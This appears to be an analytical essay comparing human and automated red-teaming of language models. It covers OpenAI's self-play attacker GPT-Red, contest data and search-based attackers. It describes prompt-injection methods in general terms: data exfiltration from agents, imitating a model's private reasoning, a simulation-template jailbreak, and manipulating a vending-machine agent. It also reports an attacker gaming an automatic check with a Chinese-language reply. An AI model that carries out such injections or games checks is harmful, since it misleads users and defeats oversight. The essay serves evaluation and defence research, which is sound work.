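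The table counts all of a user's attempts at one challenge as a single case, so its rates are per goal, with no fixed limit on attempts. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

| Approach | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | about 6,300 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Mixed | 187 | 63.1% |

The users chose their own methods, so the gap of 22 percentage points may reflect differences between the users. It does not come from automated users picking easier challenges. Based on their success rate on each challenge, manual users would have solved about 48% of the mix that automated users tried, almost exactly the share they solved of their own mix.

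Skill and persistence are more likely explanations. Someone who writes an attack script probably knows more about language models than the average visitor and is less likely to give up after a few tries. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer across all their challenges.

Mulla and colleagues also had to infer from users' behaviour who was using automation. They divided the attempts into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. Their first rules labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. They then used a classifier and two language models to sort less obvious cases. One language model flagged 580 sessions as automated and the other 881. Under the rule for short sessions, a user who tried three prompts and left counts as a manual failure.

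Most of the automation appears to have been scripting rather than reward-guided search. In Mulla and colleagues' most detailed example, a program sent variations of a database query until the 614th revealed the secret. They also mention evolutionary approaches, but they do not count how many users used a score to choose the next attack. The study is therefore better evidence that many systematic attempts work than that reward models do.

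They recommend that people find promising ideas and use programs to explore variations on them. Their figures neither support nor refute this advice. Mixed approaches did worse than automation alone, but many users may have written a program only after their manual attempts failed, which would leave the mixed group with the harder cases.

The reported solve times are too inconsistent to show which approach is faster. Mulla and colleagues give a median of 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes by hand, which would make manual solving almost eight times faster, yet they describe it as about 5.2 times faster. They also say that automation was twice as fast as manual work on a challenge called popcorn, but their table lists no manual solutions for it. Even if the figures were consistent, selection would distort the comparison, because few people write a program for a problem they can solve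 by hand in five minutes.

### A search program against 500 people

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested protected models against four kinds of attacker: people, an evolutionary search, a model trained by reinforcement learning, and a gradient method. More than 500 people took part through an online contest. Only the evolutionary search was tested on the same 29 scenarios as the people. All 29 were prompt injections against AI agents.

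At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries to the target in each. This comparison favours the people because it treats hundreds of independent contestants as one attacker. If 300 people each have a 1% chance of solving a scenario, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. The search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect it would have done much better with several fresh starts, since its results varied a lot between runs. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so extra queries within the same run would probably have helped less.

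The results are closer when the search is compared with individuals. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people.

Nasr and colleagues give two reasons in an appendix why people and programs are hard to compare. First, contestants range from experts to beginners, and some send the same attack over and over, so an average over all of them understates what a good attacker can do. Second, a program may need many more attempts than a person but finish sooner, so counting attempts does not show which is more efficient.

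The contest's rules created further differences. People did not know whether a defence was in place or which model they were attacking, and they earned more points for shorter successful prompts. They also had to get the agent to finish the user's original task, while the search only had to achieve the attacker's goal. When comparing success rates, however, the researchers counted only the attacker's goal for both.

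Neither the trained attacker nor the gradient method ran on the shared scenarios, so they cannot be ranked against people on this evidence. On one set of HarmBench goals, the trained attacker had a success rate of 98% and the gradient method 96%. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider current gradient methods unreliable and recommend attackers that work directly with text.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

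OpenAI's GPT-Red is the strongest case so far for a reward-trained attacker over people. It learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train against one another. One round goes as follows:

1. A program picks a task, such as searching a company's files, and one defender from a group of models.
2. It chooses where in the task the attack will appear and what the attack should achieve, such as sending private data to an outside address.
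3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, revises them and submits one. Only the submitted attack counts.
4. The program inserts a valid attack into the task, and the defender carries on working.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

As a defender learns to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red succeeds less often until it finds another. Wallace and colleagues saw simple commands to ignore earlier instructions at the start of training and more elaborate attacks later. In one of these later attacks, the attacker writes text that resembles the target's private reasoning, and the target acts on it as if the reasoning were its own.

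Wallace and colleagues also trained an attacker without updating the defender. It became better at attacking that defender but worse at attacking others, and it was more likely to collapse into a few kinds of attack. Updating a single defender did not prevent collapse either, which is consistent with the loss of variety that Tava measured. They found that a varied group of defenders, each robust to different attacks, gave the attacker an incentive to look for each one's particular weakness.

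To illustrate the variety of the attacks, the researchers trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had not relied on a single trick that worked on every defender. The test shows that attacks differed between defenders, but not whether attacks on the same defender differed from each other. The researchers judged that by reading samples, which they found strongly varied.

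GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series. F in the cost formula is therefore far larger than the $500 for Slingshot, and few organisations could pay it. OpenAI can spread the cost over many tests and the training of later models. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's developers, told MIT Technology Review that copying the idea would not be trivial. The team had worked on the attacker for more than a year.

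### 84% against 13%

In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios came from OpenAI's internal copy of Gray Swan's 2025 contest, and GPT-Red had not trained on them or their goals.

Much of this lead may come from access to the target rather than attacker training. GPT-5.5, without such training, roughly matched the human success rate when it wrote a single attack without testing it. Its success rate rose significantly once it could test drafts on GPT-5.1 and revise them. GPT-Red, which had both training and the same kind of access, did best. It tended to make more test calls than GPT-5.5, but Wallace and colleagues found that it still did better when both made the same number, so its training helped beyond the extra tries.

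Another experiment shows that access helps because it lets an attacker revise its attacks after each reply. An untrained attacker that did so succeeded more often than one that used the same number of calls on independent attacks, and the difference grew with the number of calls.

The human figure of 13% does not match the contest's results. Dziemian and colleagues report that people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, the lowest share for any model. Contestants must therefore have succeeded in at least 35% of the scenarios in which they attacked GPT-5.1. The 13% also cannot be their success rate per attempt, which was between 0.5% and 8.5% for every model.

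The most likely explanation is that 13% is the average success rate of stored human attacks. Wallace and colleagues say they took the contest's dataset, removed each human-written attack and had a model write a new one. The dataset, which Dziemian and colleagues compiled, holds 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, most of them on the less robust ones. Such attacks often fail on other models. For example, none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

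If this explanation is right, the comparison is between attacks that GPT-Red tailored to GPT-5.1 and attacks that people had mostly written for other models. That would also explain why a single untested attack from GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human ones. A fairer human figure would be the share of scenarios in which any person succeeded, which was at least 35%. GPT-Red's 84% could still be well above that, but the gap would be much smaller than in the published figures.

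### Did people have the same chances?

Human contestants saw the whole conversation up to the attack, knew the exact action the agent had to take, and could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judgement. GPT-Red usually sees only the user's latest message and the text it may replace. But it often receives information that contestants did not have, including feedback from judge models and the probabilities the target assigns to its words.

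The contestants split their effort across 13 models with false names, so they could not concentrate on GPT-5.1 or look up its known weaknesses. Gray Swan added GPT-5.1 only for the second of the two main waves, and the model received fewer attempts than any other. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts on every model, which suggests that people would have found more attacks on GPT-5.1 with more time, though some would have been variations on attacks they already had.

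A contestant's attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In some scenarios, the answer had to meet further conditions, such as misleading the user about what the agent had done. On the most robust models, 24% to 46% of attacks that produced the harmful action also passed the check on the answer. The comparison with GPT-Red is fair only if OpenAI applied the same conditions to its attacks.

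The human red teamers may have had a slightly easier target than GPT-Red. Gray Swan switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models, including GPT-5.1, while OpenAI may have left it on in its copy. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the stored attacks on Kimi K2, 35% succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it.

A direct test would give skilled people and GPT-Red the same target model, number of attempts and feedback, then count the scenarios each solved. It would also have to record hours and computation, because the costs would still differ greatly for the same number of attempts.

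### Tests without human opponents

Two further tests measure what GPT-Red can do but don't compare it with people. In one, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Both models had the same tools and could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Because both models had the same access, this test gives clearer evidence of the value of training than the 84% figure does.

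In the other test, GPT-Red attacked a working vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that takes orders and sets prices. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in the contest scenarios, Wallace and colleagues measured a success rate below 4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the rate for the stronger injections at about 3.8%. The rate below 4% is an average over attempts, whereas the earlier 84% is a share of scenarios, so the two are not directly comparable. At 3.8% per attempt, an attacker with 50 independent attempts at equally hard goals would succeed at least once about 86% of the time.

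GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks in the contest dataset, after a person corrected one attack wrongly graded as a success. This is weak evidence of how it would fare against people now, because the contestants wrote those attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. The model that Samvelyan and colleagues retrained also resisted stored attacks but failed against a new search for attacks.

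### Finding new kinds of failure

Wallace and colleagues warn that their result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people overall, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. Chouldechova and colleagues call manual testing critical for finding new kinds of attack. The evidence for this is mixed.

The search program in the study by Nasr and colleagues tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and disguises, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. By contrast, OpenAI credits GPT-Red with discovering the attack that imitates a model's private reasoning and worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1.

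People independently found much the same attack. Researchers outside OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that they had developed a very similar one for a hackathon that began in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the researchers first described theirs publicly. In the 2025 contest, fake reasoning was also the most successful of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, although it worked in only 4.3% of attempts. This example shows that a trained attacker can find a new class of attack, but not that it finds classes people would miss.

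The contestant behind the 63 near-copies had found a template that presents the whole interaction as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An average over all 464 contestants would obscure such a discovery by one person, but a developer would want to know about it.

People have a clearer advantage in long conversations. MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is not good at attacks that need a back-and-forth with the target, which human attackers would manage easily, and is also weaker with images. Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on both, and on jailbreaks. More training may close these gaps, as it did for single injections. For now, the multi-message attacks that Li and colleagues studied in 2024 are still a reason to use human red teamers.

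### Judging harm and testing unfamiliar systems

Trained attackers exploit errors in automatic checks, so someone has to decide whether their successes matter. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target had to avoid emojis, symbols and pictograms. An attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. A person would see at once that answering in Chinese harms nobody. Wallace and colleagues describe exploiting such ambiguous cases as a common trick of their attackers.

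Nasr and colleagues also needed people to correct their scoring. Contestants could appeal when the automatic check rejected an attack, and human judges ruled on the appeals. The researchers then read all the successful attacks to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring. Ganguli and colleagues found, however, that people who reviewed the same conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

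People must do some work before an automated attacker can test an unfamiliar system. A reward-guided attacker needs a goal, a judge and a place to practise. For the vending machine, people described the system to GPT-Red, gave it a simulation and chose the three goals. GPT-Red's success shows that it can attack a kind of product it has not trained on, but not that it would have recognised, without being told, that cancelling a stranger's order was a failure worth looking for.

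Developers already divide red teaming between people and automated systems. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes using outside experts in both manual and automated tests of new systems. The company sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person has found and has it look for every variation. Dylan Hunn, another GPT-Red developer, told MIT Technology Review that the model is much more persistent than a person at this kind of refinement. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, expects human expertise to stay important but would like a way to tell where human testing is needed most.
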